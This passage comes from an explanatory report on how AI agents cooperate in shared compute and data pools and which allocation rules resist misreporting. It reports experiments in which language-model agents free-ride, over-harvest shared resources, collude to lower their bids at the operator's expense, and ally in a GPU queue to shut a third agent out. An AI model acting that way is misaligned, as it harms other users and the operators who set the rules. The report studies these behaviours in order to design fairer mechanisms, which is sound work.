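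The cause was therefore imperfect matching. On average, participants' tables followed the line

contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × (average of the others).

If everyone followed this line and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, and settle near 1.7. The real decline was slower because people only partly revised their expectations.

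Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation breaks down even without free-riders, who only speed up the process. This seems right, though their simulation of identical players supports it less than it appears to, because the average line already includes the free-riders' zero contributions. Removing those zeros raises the slope only to about 0.55, which is still well below 1.

By the end, all types of participant behaved much like free-riders, though fewer than a quarter had free-riders' preferences. A designer who reads only the late logs of a failing pool would therefore badly overestimate how many of its agents are selfish.

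The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose k of n agents free-ride, and each matcher gives s hours for every hour the others give on average. Each round's contributions are then s × (1 − k/(n − 1)) times the previous round's. With five agents and one free-rider, contributions fall by 40% a round if s is 0.8, compared with 25% if s is 1. A designer can estimate s from the agents' contribution tables before putting the agents together.

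### Written strategies in groups of 4 to 256

Language models often stop contributing abruptly. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write a strategy for a repeated game and then turn it into code. Half the prompts asked for a group-minded strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. From these they drew groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 strategies, with every possible number of selfish members, and ran each game for 20 rounds.

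In the public goods game, each player contributes one unit or nothing, and the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally. Players learn only how many others contributed. The welfare score is the share of moves that are contributions. If group-minded agents always contributed and selfish ones never did, welfare would fall in a straight line as the selfish share rose. With Claude and GPT, it instead dropped sharply once the group-minded share fell to around 40%, and groups of GPT strategies with a selfish majority came close to the worst possible outcome.

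This follows from the strategies' code. A typical group-minded GPT strategy contributes in the first round, then continues as long as at least half the group, including itself, contributed in the previous round. In the five-agent pool, that means at least three agents. If there were one free-rider and the other four agents followed this rule, they would keep contributing even if one of them missed a single round. With two free-riders, the other three would also keep contributing, but one missed contribution would leave only two contributors, and all three would then stop for good. With three free-riders, the other two would stop after the first round and never start again.

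A typical group-minded Claude strategy is more forgiving. It always contributes if at least half of the others did, contributes 70% of the time if at least a quarter did, and contributes 25% of the time even if nobody did. In a group of two agents with this rule and three free-riders, each of the two would contribute in about 45% of rounds.

These thresholds make economic sense because, when contributions are doubled, contributors do better than if nobody contributed only when more than half the group contributes. The agents seem to tolerate being worse off than free-riders as long as they still do better than if nobody contributed. This behavior is closer to a worst-off objective than to inequity aversion, which predicts that one free-rider in a group of four would be enough to stop everyone from contributing. But an agent with a fixed weight on the lowest payoff would not stop contributing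 once contributors no longer did better than if nobody contributed.

Gemini's strategies kept welfare high even in groups where every strategy came from a prompt labelled selfish, because many of those strategies started by contributing and responded when others contributed. The prompt's label was therefore a poor predictor of whether a strategy would free-ride.

The common-pool game was harsher. Players harvest a regrowing stock either with restraint or intensively, and if everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left. In groups of four, Gemini did well with any mix of group-minded and selfish strategies, but in groups of 64 even its group-minded strategies reached only half of the possible welfare. Claude and GPT did well at every group size when all members were group-minded, but when most were selfish, they did worse as groups got larger.

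Part of the effect of group size comes from how the games were set up. In the public goods game, the total return on a contribution is always two units, however many players share it. The marginal return therefore falls from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64, and the weight λ that an altruist needs in order to contribute rises from 0.5 to 0.97. So the result applies to a fixed amount of compute divided among more and more agents, and much less to a jointly trained model.

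### One cooperative model among four others

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn as they play, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents couldn't revise their code during a game. Five agents move around a grid and collect apples, and each is told that only the apples it eats count towards its score. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and the agents have to discover the map's rules. They can't talk to each other, but each keeps notes and carries a short list of lessons into the next trial.

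In one game, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, so cleaning is a public good. Each team was five copies of one model, and for nearly all of the eight models tested, fewer agents cleaned in later trials. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In some teams, such as those of Claude Opus 5.5, this was partly a division of labour, since total cleaning and scores stayed high. In others, including those of GPT-6 Sol, cleaning and scores both fell.

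Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude scored far below what it earned among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Claude behaved as an altruist would in the GPU pool, although self-interest could also produce some of this behaviour. No one gets apples unless the river is clean, so an agent that expects no help may do best by cleaning it alone.

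The other game involves a common-pool resource, an orchard where eaten apples grow back only if other apples still hang nearby. No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest, but their orchards died sooner in trials after the second, as the agents concluded that even copies of the same model would take whatever they left. In the mixed team, Claude stopped leaving apples for regrowth, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and the orchard was bare as early as in teams made up of just one of the other models.

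The same model, with the same instruction about its score, kept contributing to the public good but stopped limiting what it took from the common-pool resource. This fits a difference between the games, since other agents can take an apple left on a tree but can't take away a contribution. The experiment is small, with three sampled maps for each game, and Claude might have learned different lessons with different partners.

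### Half-altruistic and half-selfish societies

Adding altruists to a group does not always make a shared fish stock last longer. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares all-altruistic, evenly mixed and all-selfish groups of villagers who fish one lake. Each villager must eat a fixed amount every round and starves when its savings run out. A run ends when the fish stock collapses or the first villager starves. The villagers can also punish one another, see how others are doing, and vote on a common policy.

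The researchers began with simple rule-based agents. When the lake's fish stock regrew slowly, altruistic groups survived longest. When it regrew three times as fast, altruists caught too little and starved, while selfish groups did better. Mixed groups did best because their variety helped them find a good level of fishing. However, differences in punishment may explain some of these results. In the description of the simulation, selfish agents punish less than altruists, but in the listed settings they punish far more often, with a probability of 40% to 50%, compared with at most 10% for altruists.

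The researchers then ran seven language models for up to 50 rounds. Each agent started with a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". On the poor lake, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started as altruists, while the smaller ones collapsed early whatever the mix of altruistic and selfish agents. On the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish, and mixed groups had no consistent advantage.

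The share of altruists explained only about 2% of the variation in survival on either lake. The choice of model explained 28% on the rich lake and 6% on the poor one. On the poor lake, differences in how models responded to the mix explained a further 11%. These figures are rough, with ten runs per condition, but they suggest that the number of agents told to be altruistic is a poor predictor of the outcome. The agents rewrote their personal strategies every round, so the initial instruction may have lost its influence. "Altruistic" here also meant fishing less, which is a habit rather than an objective. An agent with a total-welfare objective would fish more on a rich lake if its neighbours were not using the fish.

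### Agents that contribute whatever is at stake

All the preference models assume that an agent's contribution depends on the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested this assumption with a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 units in total, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all remaining units with a probability p that the players know. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half.

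At every risk above zero, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite all contributed about 20 units, and Grok 4.20 contributed much more. At zero risk, only Luna stopped contributing, although a contribution then lowers the giver's payoff and helps nobody. A self-interested agent, an altruist and an agent that prioritises the worst-off player would all keep their units, so no weight on others' payoffs can explain the other four models' contributions. A tester who fitted such a weight would wrongly interpret a habit as generosity. When asked separately, three of the models could mostly identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

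Huynh and colleagues also grouped each model with five scripted partners that never contributed, which made the target unreachable. Over ten rounds, Claude gave about 8 units, Luna 9 and Gemini 14, and these three stopped almost completely once the group could no longer succeed. Qwen and Grok gave about 30 each, more than a third of it after that point. Agents that match their partners' contributions would have cut their own quickly. Qwen gave more with free-riders than with copies of itself.

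These habits keep contributions to a pool from gradually declining, but they don't protect it from a partner with a different habit. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target by giving exactly the 120 units needed. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and the Gemini agents had contributed no surplus to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude or Grok agents, which tend to contribute more than needed, could still reach the target with the same partner. When a pool needs a minimum contribution, a small surplus therefore helps protect it against a single unreliable member.

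### When users copy whoever does best

So far, the mix of agents in each group has been fixed. In practice, a user whose assistant does badly may switch to the model or instructions of someone who is doing better. Within any one group, an agent that contributes less than the others ends up with more, so a user who compares their agent only with others in its group will learn to free-ride. Contributors can spread only if groups with many of them do so much better than other groups that contributors come out ahead of free-riders on average.

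Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and either the group-minded or the selfish attitude. In every generation the users played in random groups. Each then looked at one random other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude the better the other had done. The table shows the averages at the end of 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

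| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold (half must contribute) | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If half the users are group-minded, one in sixteen groups of four consists only of group-minded users, but almost no groups of 64 do. Small groups therefore let contributors benefit from one another. In the large public goods groups, 11% of users were still group-minded but only 4% of moves were contributions, so most of the remaining conditional cooperators had stopped cooperating.

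The simulated users had only a weak tendency to copy success. A user who saw someone doing better by a tenth of the full payoff range copied them with a probability of about 52%, compared with 50% for someone doing equally well. Over many generations, this slight bias was enough to reduce the share of group-minded users. Stronger imitation generally reduced that share further, though in the small common-pool groups it raised welfare by favouring Gemini. The simulation leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, both of which would slow the process, and Willis and colleagues do not claim to predict how long it would take.

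Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their five models and found that population size matters as well as group size. When six agents in a single group copied one another, imitation favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute least. At a risk of 90%, groups formed by imitation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. When 30 agents mixed in random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and its groups reached the target. The change occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents. The two studies are consistent, with imitation least harmful when agents work in small groups and compare themselves with agents in other groups.

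Showing agents how well their peers are doing can have a similar effect within a single run. When Gupta and colleagues removed the common vote from their villages but still let agents see one another's payoffs, the villages lasted 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds for villages with neither feature. Villages that started selfish but had a vote and no information about peers lasted 38.2 rounds.

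### Selfish by instruction and selfish by training

Willis and colleagues created their selfish agents by giving ordinary models a selfish prompt, as did Gupta and colleagues. Guo and colleagues told every agent that only its own score counted. None of these experiments included a model that developers had trained to maximise its own payoff, so they show more clearly what users can do to a pool than what developers can do.

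Telling a model to consider only its own payoff leaves much of its usual behaviour in place. Huynh and colleagues told agents in the disaster game that only their own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, but Grok still gave 36.7. At a risk of 10%, where keeping everything earns far more on average, Claude and Gemini went back to giving about 20. Extreme caution could explain this, or the instruction may have stopped them from contributing only where it was obviously pointless. Huynh and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's conduct, may teach models to give a fair share by default, but they did not test this.

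The effect of an instruction also depends on its wording. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, when the instruction used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who asks for a "collective" assistant may get one that over-harvests.

Researchers have fine-tuned models on the choices of a payoff-maximising agent in two-player dilemmas. This would probably leave less of a model's habit of cooperating than instructing it to free-ride does. A model trained this way would not contribute at the start unless it expected to gain, so tests with instructed free-riders may understate how quickly trained ones would drain a shared pool. But training could also keep the pool going for longer. An agent that plans well for its own benefit might contribute until shortly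 before the end, because free-riding beside agents that match others' contributions stops benefiting it after three rounds.

Selfishness is easier to remove and detect when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from training. A user can delete a selfish instruction in a minute, and a platform that sees the prompts can look for one. Trained selfishness is present in every copy of the model but doesn't appear in the prompt, so a platform can detect it only from what the agents do.

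## Choosing how shared compute is divided

An operator who cannot see or change agents' objectives can still decide how to divide the pool's compute among them. A good rule leaves a self-interested agent little to gain by grabbing more or by lying about its needs. Computer scientists judge such rules mainly by three properties. A rule is *efficient* if no unit of compute stays idle while some agent could use it. It is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better by misreporting its demand. It offers a *sharing incentive* if every agent does at least as well in the pool as it would with a fixed share of its own.

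### Equal quotas and max-min fairness

The simplest rule is an equal quota. On the server with 20 TFLOPS, each of the five agents may use up to 4. Agents gain nothing by lying about their needs because requests above the quota have no effect. However, if two agents need only 1 TFLOPS each, 6 TFLOPS sit idle even when the other three agents could use them.

Under *max-min fairness*, capacity that some agents don't need goes to those that asked for more. The operator raises all allocations equally from zero. Each agent's allocation stops rising once it meets the request, and the others keep rising until the capacity runs out. Suppose five agents share 20 TFLOPS and ask for 2, 3, 4, 8 and 8. The first three get all they asked for, and the other two get 5.5 each from the remaining 11.

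If the agent that needs 3 claims to need 8, it receives about 4.7 but can use only 3. An agent that already gets less than it wants gains nothing by asking for more, because a request only caps what the agent can receive. If all five agents ask for 8, each gets 4, twice what each got when overload reduced the server's output.

The proof that agents gain nothing by lying assumes that compute beyond an agent's stated need is worthless to it. That is doubtful for language-model agents, which can nearly always use spare tokens to reason longer or check their work again. The agent that needs 3 then has a reason to take 4.7 by overstating its need, even if the last 1.7 are worth little to it, and the two agents with the largest needs lose about 0.8 each. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) cites earlier work showing that once extra units have some value, a rule that doesn't know future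 demands cannot combine efficiency with either strategy-proofness or a sharing incentive.

Both rules also depend on what counts as one agent. A user who opens a second account gets a second share, so the operator should tie shares to whoever pays the bill.

### How the rule differs from a worst-off objective

Max-min fairness gives priority to the smallest allocation, just as a worst-off (maximin) objective gives priority to the lowest payoff. Because the scheduler enforces the rule, it protects the smallest allocation regardless of which agents are in the pool or whether any of them care about it. This is useful because the models that Hosseini and Khanna tested gave the worst-off person a fairly low priority.

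The rule covers less than the objective, though, because a scheduler divides TFLOPS without taking payoffs into account. Suppose two agents each ask for 8 TFLOPS and get 5.5, but one has a private cluster to fall back on and the other will miss a deadline. The rule treats them alike, whereas an agent with the cluster and a strong enough worst-off objective would give up some of its 5.5. The rule also only divides what has been contributed and cannot make anyone contribute. In the pool of GPU-hours, agents with a worst-off objective can keep one another contributing.

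The rule also does not account for the total value agents get. An agent with a small allocation gets the next unit even if another agent would get ten times as much value from it.

### Dominant resource fairness

Most jobs need several resources at once, and different jobs need them in different proportions. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, extended max-min fairness to this case. In their standard example, two users share 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. A user's *dominant resource* is the one of which each of its tasks takes the largest fraction of the pool, and the rule equalises the users' shares of their dominant resources:

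| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Needs per task | 1 CPU, 4 GB | 3 CPUs, 1 GB |
| Fraction of all CPUs per task | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Fraction of all memory per task | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Dominant resource | Memory | CPUs |
| Tasks it can run | 3 | 2 |
| Receives | 3 CPUs, 12 GB | 6 CPUs, 2 GB |
| Share of its dominant resource | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If A runs x tasks and B runs y, equal dominant shares require 2x/9 = y/3, so x = 1.5y. Together the tasks use x + 3y CPUs, and setting this equal to 9 gives y = 2 and x = 3. These tasks use 14 GB of memory, and neither user could run anything on the remaining 4 GB without more CPUs. If the operator had given each user half of each resource, A could have run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, so both gain from sharing.

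Giving every user the same number of tasks would be simpler, but *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) points out that this rule is not strategy-proof and that its result depends on how users define a task. In the example, each user would run 2.25 tasks. If A then counted every two of its tasks as one, it would get 1.8 of these larger tasks, equal to 3.6 of the original ones. Under dominant resource fairness, A would run 3 original tasks even after making this change.

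Overstating a need doesn't help A either. If A claims 2 CPUs per task, it gets enough memory for only 2.25 tasks, and B drops from 2 tasks to 1.5. The rule therefore gives a self-interested agent no reason to lie, but an agent that wants to hurt a competitor may still find a lie worthwhile. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) describes a strategy by which users who inflate their demands receive more resources under the rule, and proposes a faster approximation that favours small demands. However, an agent that receives more resources doesn't necessarily finish more work. For example, if A claims 6 GB per task, it receives 13.5 GB instead of 12 but has CPUs for only 2.25 tasks.

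Other ways of balancing several resources are easier to exploit. *Proportional fairness* picks the division where any change would make some users lose more, in percentage terms, than the others gain. It would give A about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.64, using all the CPUs and memory. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) explains that a user who knows the others' needs can gain by overstating its need for a resource that isn't its dominant one. Here, B can go from 1.64 tasks to 1.8 by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

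### Dividing capacity by bids

None of these rules depends on how much a unit is worth to the agent that gets it. If agents can pay, the operator can ask for bids. Under the *Kelly mechanism*, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the sum of all bids.

If agents treat the price as given, this division yields the highest possible total value. But an agent's own bid pushes up the price, and a self-interested agent that realises this bids less. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to another, and the value each gets is proportional to its share. The best total is 2, when the first agent gets everything. In equilibrium, the first agent bids 4/9 and the second bids 2/9, so the second gets a third of the capacity and the total falls to 5/3, or 83% of the best. *Competition and Cooperation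 of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof that such bidding always preserves at least three quarters of the best total.

They also ran the mechanism with agents built on Gemini Pro. In the two-agent version, each agent valued the whole capacity at 2. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled at the equilibrium, where each bids 0.5 and gains 0.5 after paying. Under another prompt, the agents cut their bids together over ten rounds. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but gains 0.9.

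That prompt included an explanation that joint cuts would save money, and instructions to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The result therefore shows that the agents can carry out such a plan, but not that they would think of it themselves. When the prompt included only an instruction to maximise their payoff over many rounds, the agents changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on their starting bids.

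Yao and colleagues count the lower bids as a gain in social welfare, but this holds only if the operator's lost revenue doesn't matter to anyone. The two agents in this example each get half the capacity whenever their bids are equal, so they gain exactly what the operator loses. An operator that depends on the revenue can publish only the total of the bids, since larger groups of agents that saw only the total failed to reach the cooperative outcome. For a public good, individual contributions need to be visible, because agents that match each other's contributions have to see who gave what.

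Bidding also favours agents with more money and skill. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. It suggests that agents could trade in their own currency, partly separate from ordinary money.

### Repaying agents that used less than their share

A rule can be fair in each period and still treat agents very unequally over time. Zahedi and Freeman give an example with three agents that each own one unit of a pool. Over three periods, each needs six units in total, but agent 3 needs all of its six at the end:

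| | Needs in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Max-min fairness in each period | With credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| Agent 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| Agent 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | 0, 0, 3 (total 3) |

Max-min fairness doesn't account for past allocations, so agent 3 lends its unit twice and never gets it back. The right-hand column uses LendRecoup, the rule Zahedi and Freeman propose. An agent earns a credit for each unit of its own that it leaves to others and loses one for each unit it takes beyond its own. In a shortage, each agent is first entitled to its own unit plus its credit balance. By the third period, agent 3 has 2 credits and the others have −1 each, so agent 3 may claim all three units and the others none.

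Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) built Karma, the best-known rule of this kind, for shared memory in data centres. Each user has a guaranteed minimum in every period, set as a fraction of its fair share. A user earns credits when others borrow the unused part of its minimum, and also receives some free credits each period. It spends one credit for every unit it takes above the minimum. When units are scarce, the user with the most credits gets priority. In an example with three users whose demands are equal on average, applying max-min fairness separately in each of five periods gave one user 10 units in total and another 5. Karma gave all three 8. On real workloads, it kept average performance the same while cutting the disparity between users by a factor of up to about 2.4.

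Credits also change what an agent can gain by lying. Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that a Karma user never gains by overstating its demand, because it would spend credits on units it can't use. It can gain by understating its demand and saving credits for a better time, but by no more than a factor of 1.5, and only if it knows every user's future demands. In a pool of ten users, if it guesses those demands wrong, it may end up with a sixth of what it would have received by reporting honestly. These proofs cover the version of Karma without a guaranteed minimum.

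Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule that treats agents alike can be efficient, strategy-proof and *credit-fair*. Strategy-proof means that agents can't gain by lying, and credit-fair roughly means that they can reclaim what they have lent. In their counterexample, an agent hides its need for one unit in the first period. It loses that unit but later gains 1.5, raising its total over five periods from 4 to 4.5. An AI agent that plans its jobs in advance might know its own future demand, but it would rarely know everyone else's.

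Agents can also lose by sharing under Karma. In Zahedi and Freeman's simulation of 50 agents, with demands taken from Google's computing clusters, about 36% of agents got less under Karma than they would have got from their own resources without sharing, and the hardest hit lost about 4%. No agent lost by sharing under LendRecoup. But Karma kept totals more equal relative to what agents had put in. Its guaranteed minimum also prevents agents from getting nothing in a period, as agents 1 and 2 did under LendRecoup in the third period, which would be unacceptable for a service that must always stay up.

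When a machine can run only one job at a time, the operator has to choose whose job to run, but may not know which matters most. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with artificial credits that have no use outside the pool. Every agent starts with a budget of credits. In each round, the operator picks at random among the agents that ask for the machine. The winner pays in credits, and pays less when fewer agents asked.

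With five agents and 100 rounds, an agent would ideally get the machine in the 20 rounds it values most. If it asks for the machine only when a round's value to it is in the top fifth, it can expect close to 62.5% of that ideal value over a long run, even if the other four conspire against it. No rule can guarantee more than about 63% for groups of every size. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on the other agents' objectives, it strongly protects a considerate agent among selfish ones.

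### When agents can move one another up the queue

A rule protects agents only if they cannot rearrange the order it sets. Huang and colleagues tested this with three self-interested agents, A, B and C, that queued in that order for one GPU. Each agent's job had a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The GPU's first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for a first stage at the low price, and earned $500 on completing it. A second stage at the high price would cost $600, more than any agent could have.

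An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue, while going to the back itself. A used this privilege after its first stage in four of six trials and never chose B. It sometimes described C as an ally and sometimes aimed to unsettle its competitors at no cost to itself. C often moved A to the front in return. When the privilege was free, A and C tended to take turns and use up all 20 cheap hours, so both finished their jobs and B couldn't afford even to start. When each use cost $80, A and C stopped cooperating earlier, and C completed only its first stage.

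The loophole is clear from the rules, but six trials are too few for the frequencies to mean much. The frequencies are also hard to reconcile, because the study reports how C responded to A's favour in six trials, although A granted it in at most four.

The plain queue wasn't a good rule for this pool either. If nobody had used the privilege, all three agents would have finished their first stage after 18 hours, and the two cheap hours left would have been too few for any of them to complete its job. An equal split of 6⅔ cheap hours each would also complete no jobs. The cheap hours are enough for exactly two jobs, so a lottery for two places would complete as many jobs as the alliance did and give every agent, including B, a two-in-three chance of a place. Credits could then put the loser first next time.

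### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents can also waste compute when their interests hardly conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) let language-model agents choose between two servers. Server A failed and then recovered to a capacity of six jobs per round, while B could always handle two. The status report lagged by two rounds, so it still listed A as down after it recovered.

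Agents rarely tried A until they had a reason to. In one version, a 69-word note explaining that A might recover cut the share of deadlines GPT-6 Luna missed from 60.9% to 6.8%. In another test, nine agents had one job each and a single round left, and each saw a record of a successful request to A. Most models sent all nine jobs to A, which completed six, and none to B. An agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B, so even purely self-interested agents would have had reason to spread out.

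The agents had identical prompts, so they tended to make the same choice. Telling them how many others were competing did not reliably help. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction about what to do with it, helped two of four models a great deal. The table shows how many of the eight possible jobs the groups completed on average:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
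|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

If each agent independently chose A with a probability of 74%, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average, the most possible when agents choose independently with the same probability. Sol and Haiku averaged 7.46 when an explicit rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Completing all eight jobs reliably requires someone to assign them. An operator that sees the queue and knows both servers' capacities can do this with a few lines of code, and should not leave the choice to the agents. The loss also disappeared when there were only six jobs or when agents had a second round, so it matters most when the pool is nearly full and deadlines are close.

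### Fair scheduling on language-model servers

Choosing a rule is harder on a server that runs a language model, because equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal service. The server processes many requests together in a *batch* and keeps intermediate results for each in GPU memory. A client with many long requests can delay other clients' requests and push their results out of memory.

Schedulers such as VTC even out the amount of service, counted in tokens, that clients receive over time. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Latency Fairness* that this doesn't guarantee prompt replies. In their test, one client flooded a server with requests while a second stayed within its share. The second client waited 3.2 seconds for the first token of a reply under their own scheduler, FairInference, 28 times as long under VTC, and 66 times as long without a fairness rule. FairInference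 sets a deadline for each token by estimating when it would be ready if the client had a fair share of the hardware to itself, then adding a fixed tolerance.

Long requests also slow down short ones in the same batch, because the longest request largely determines how long each step takes. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (Yao and Zhou, 2026) presents a scheduler that limits how much the requests in a batch can differ in length so far. It achieves at least three quarters of the best throughput possible under the same limit. Clients that pay by the token have no incentive to avoid slowing others down, so the scheduler has to control this.

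Agents are harder to serve fairly because they make many calls in a row, and the delays add up. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an agent's *slowdown*, the time its calls take on the shared server, including waiting, divided by the time they would take if the agent had the server to itself. The paper then adjusts this for how busy the server is, so a high figure means the agent got less than an equal share. Its system, Duru, gives priority to agents that have fallen behind. Duru cut the 99th-percentile slowdown, which only the worst-treated 1% of agents exceed, by 44% on average, and its throughput was 92% to 127% of that of the best existing systems.

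Duru works out each agent's needs from the calls it has already made, so an agent can't gain by overstating them. Its benchmark gives each top-level agent one share, which the agent must split with any sub-agents. Starting twenty sub-agents therefore doesn't entitle an agent to a larger share, but a user who starts twenty separate top-level agents is still entitled to twenty shares.

### Matching the rule to what the operator can observe

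The choice depends mostly on what the operator can measure and whether agents can pay:

| What the operator can observe | Payments | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only who owns each agent | None | Equal quotas | Idle capacity |
| Demand for one resource | None | Max-min fairness | Overclaiming, if spare compute has some value |
| What each task needs of several resources | None | Dominant resource fairness | False claims can hurt others |
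| Use over many periods | Credits for unused shares | Karma or LendRecoup | Agents with foresight can gain by hiding demand |
| Only who asks, for a machine that runs one job at a time | Artificial credits | Random draw with a charge for winning | Urgent jobs can lose the draw |
| Bids | Money | Kelly mechanism | Wealthier agents get more, and bidders may collude |

Equal quotas suit a small pool in which all agents are busy most of the time, because little capacity sits idle. They are also the safest choice if the operator suspects that agents would lie to harm one another, because one agent's report doesn't affect another's quota. Max-min fairness is better when demand varies and the operator can measure actual use instead of relying on requests. Real payments make most sense between firms, where a unit of compute may be worth far more to one agent than to another and the operator has no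 other way to find out. Within one company, payments only move money between departments, and credits can show which agents need compute most without favouring the department with the largest budget.

A credit system requires users to keep the same identity. Under Karma, a newcomer starts with the average balance of the existing users, so a user that has borrowed heavily would gain by leaving and signing up again under a new name. An operator that can't prevent this is better off with a rule that ignores past usage.

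The operator also has to decide how long an agent may receive less than its share of compute. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) argues that fairness over the whole period of use reduces total welfare less than fairness at every moment. That favours credits for training runs and other long jobs that can wait. An agent that answers customers cannot make up for an hour without compute by getting double the next day, so it needs a guaranteed minimum in every period, even if the agents' total shares end up less equal.

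## Choosing how a data pool rewards contributions

The operator of a data pool can copy a trained model for every member at almost no cost, but it has to persuade members to collect enough data to train the model. Data quality is also hard to judge, since invented records can look real. Members may want different models, because each cares about its own patients or customers. The operator's main way to influence members is to give some of them a less accurate copy of the model than others.

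### Twenty-five hospitals estimating one average

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, study a very simple data pool. Each of N agents wants to know the same average, and the records it can collect scatter around that average with variance σ². An estimate from T pooled records has an expected squared error of σ²/T. Each record costs c, measured in the same units as the error, so an agent that collects n of the T records bears a burden of

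σ²/T + c × n.

An agent working alone minimises its burden by collecting σ/√c records. In a pool of T records, collecting one more lowers the agent's own error by about σ²/T² and adds c to its burden. Self-interested agents therefore stop when the whole pool holds σ/√c records, the same number one agent would collect alone. But each record lowers the error of all N agents, so the group's total burden, Nσ²/T + cT, is lowest when the pool is √N times as large.

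Suppose 25 hospitals form a pool, with σ² = 100 and c = 0.01:

| | Records per hospital | Records behind each estimate | Error | Burden per hospital | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Pool of self-interested hospitals, equal shares | 4 | 100 | 1 | 1.04 | 26 |
| Best for the group | 20 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 |

Pooling saves the self-interested hospitals money but does not improve their estimates. They cannot sustain the arrangement in the bottom row, where each hospital collects 20 records, because any one of them can cut its burden from 0.40 to 0.21 by collecting nothing while the other 24 continue.

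Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that if costs differ, only the agent with the lowest cost contributes to a plain pool, and it collects just what it would have collected alone. If one hospital paid 0.0064 per record, it would collect 125 records and the others none. When a problem is too expensive for any agent to tackle alone, nobody contributes to the plain pool, even though sharing would help most in such cases. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that a law requiring makers of self-driving cars to share their data could fail in this way, because each firm would respond by collecting less.

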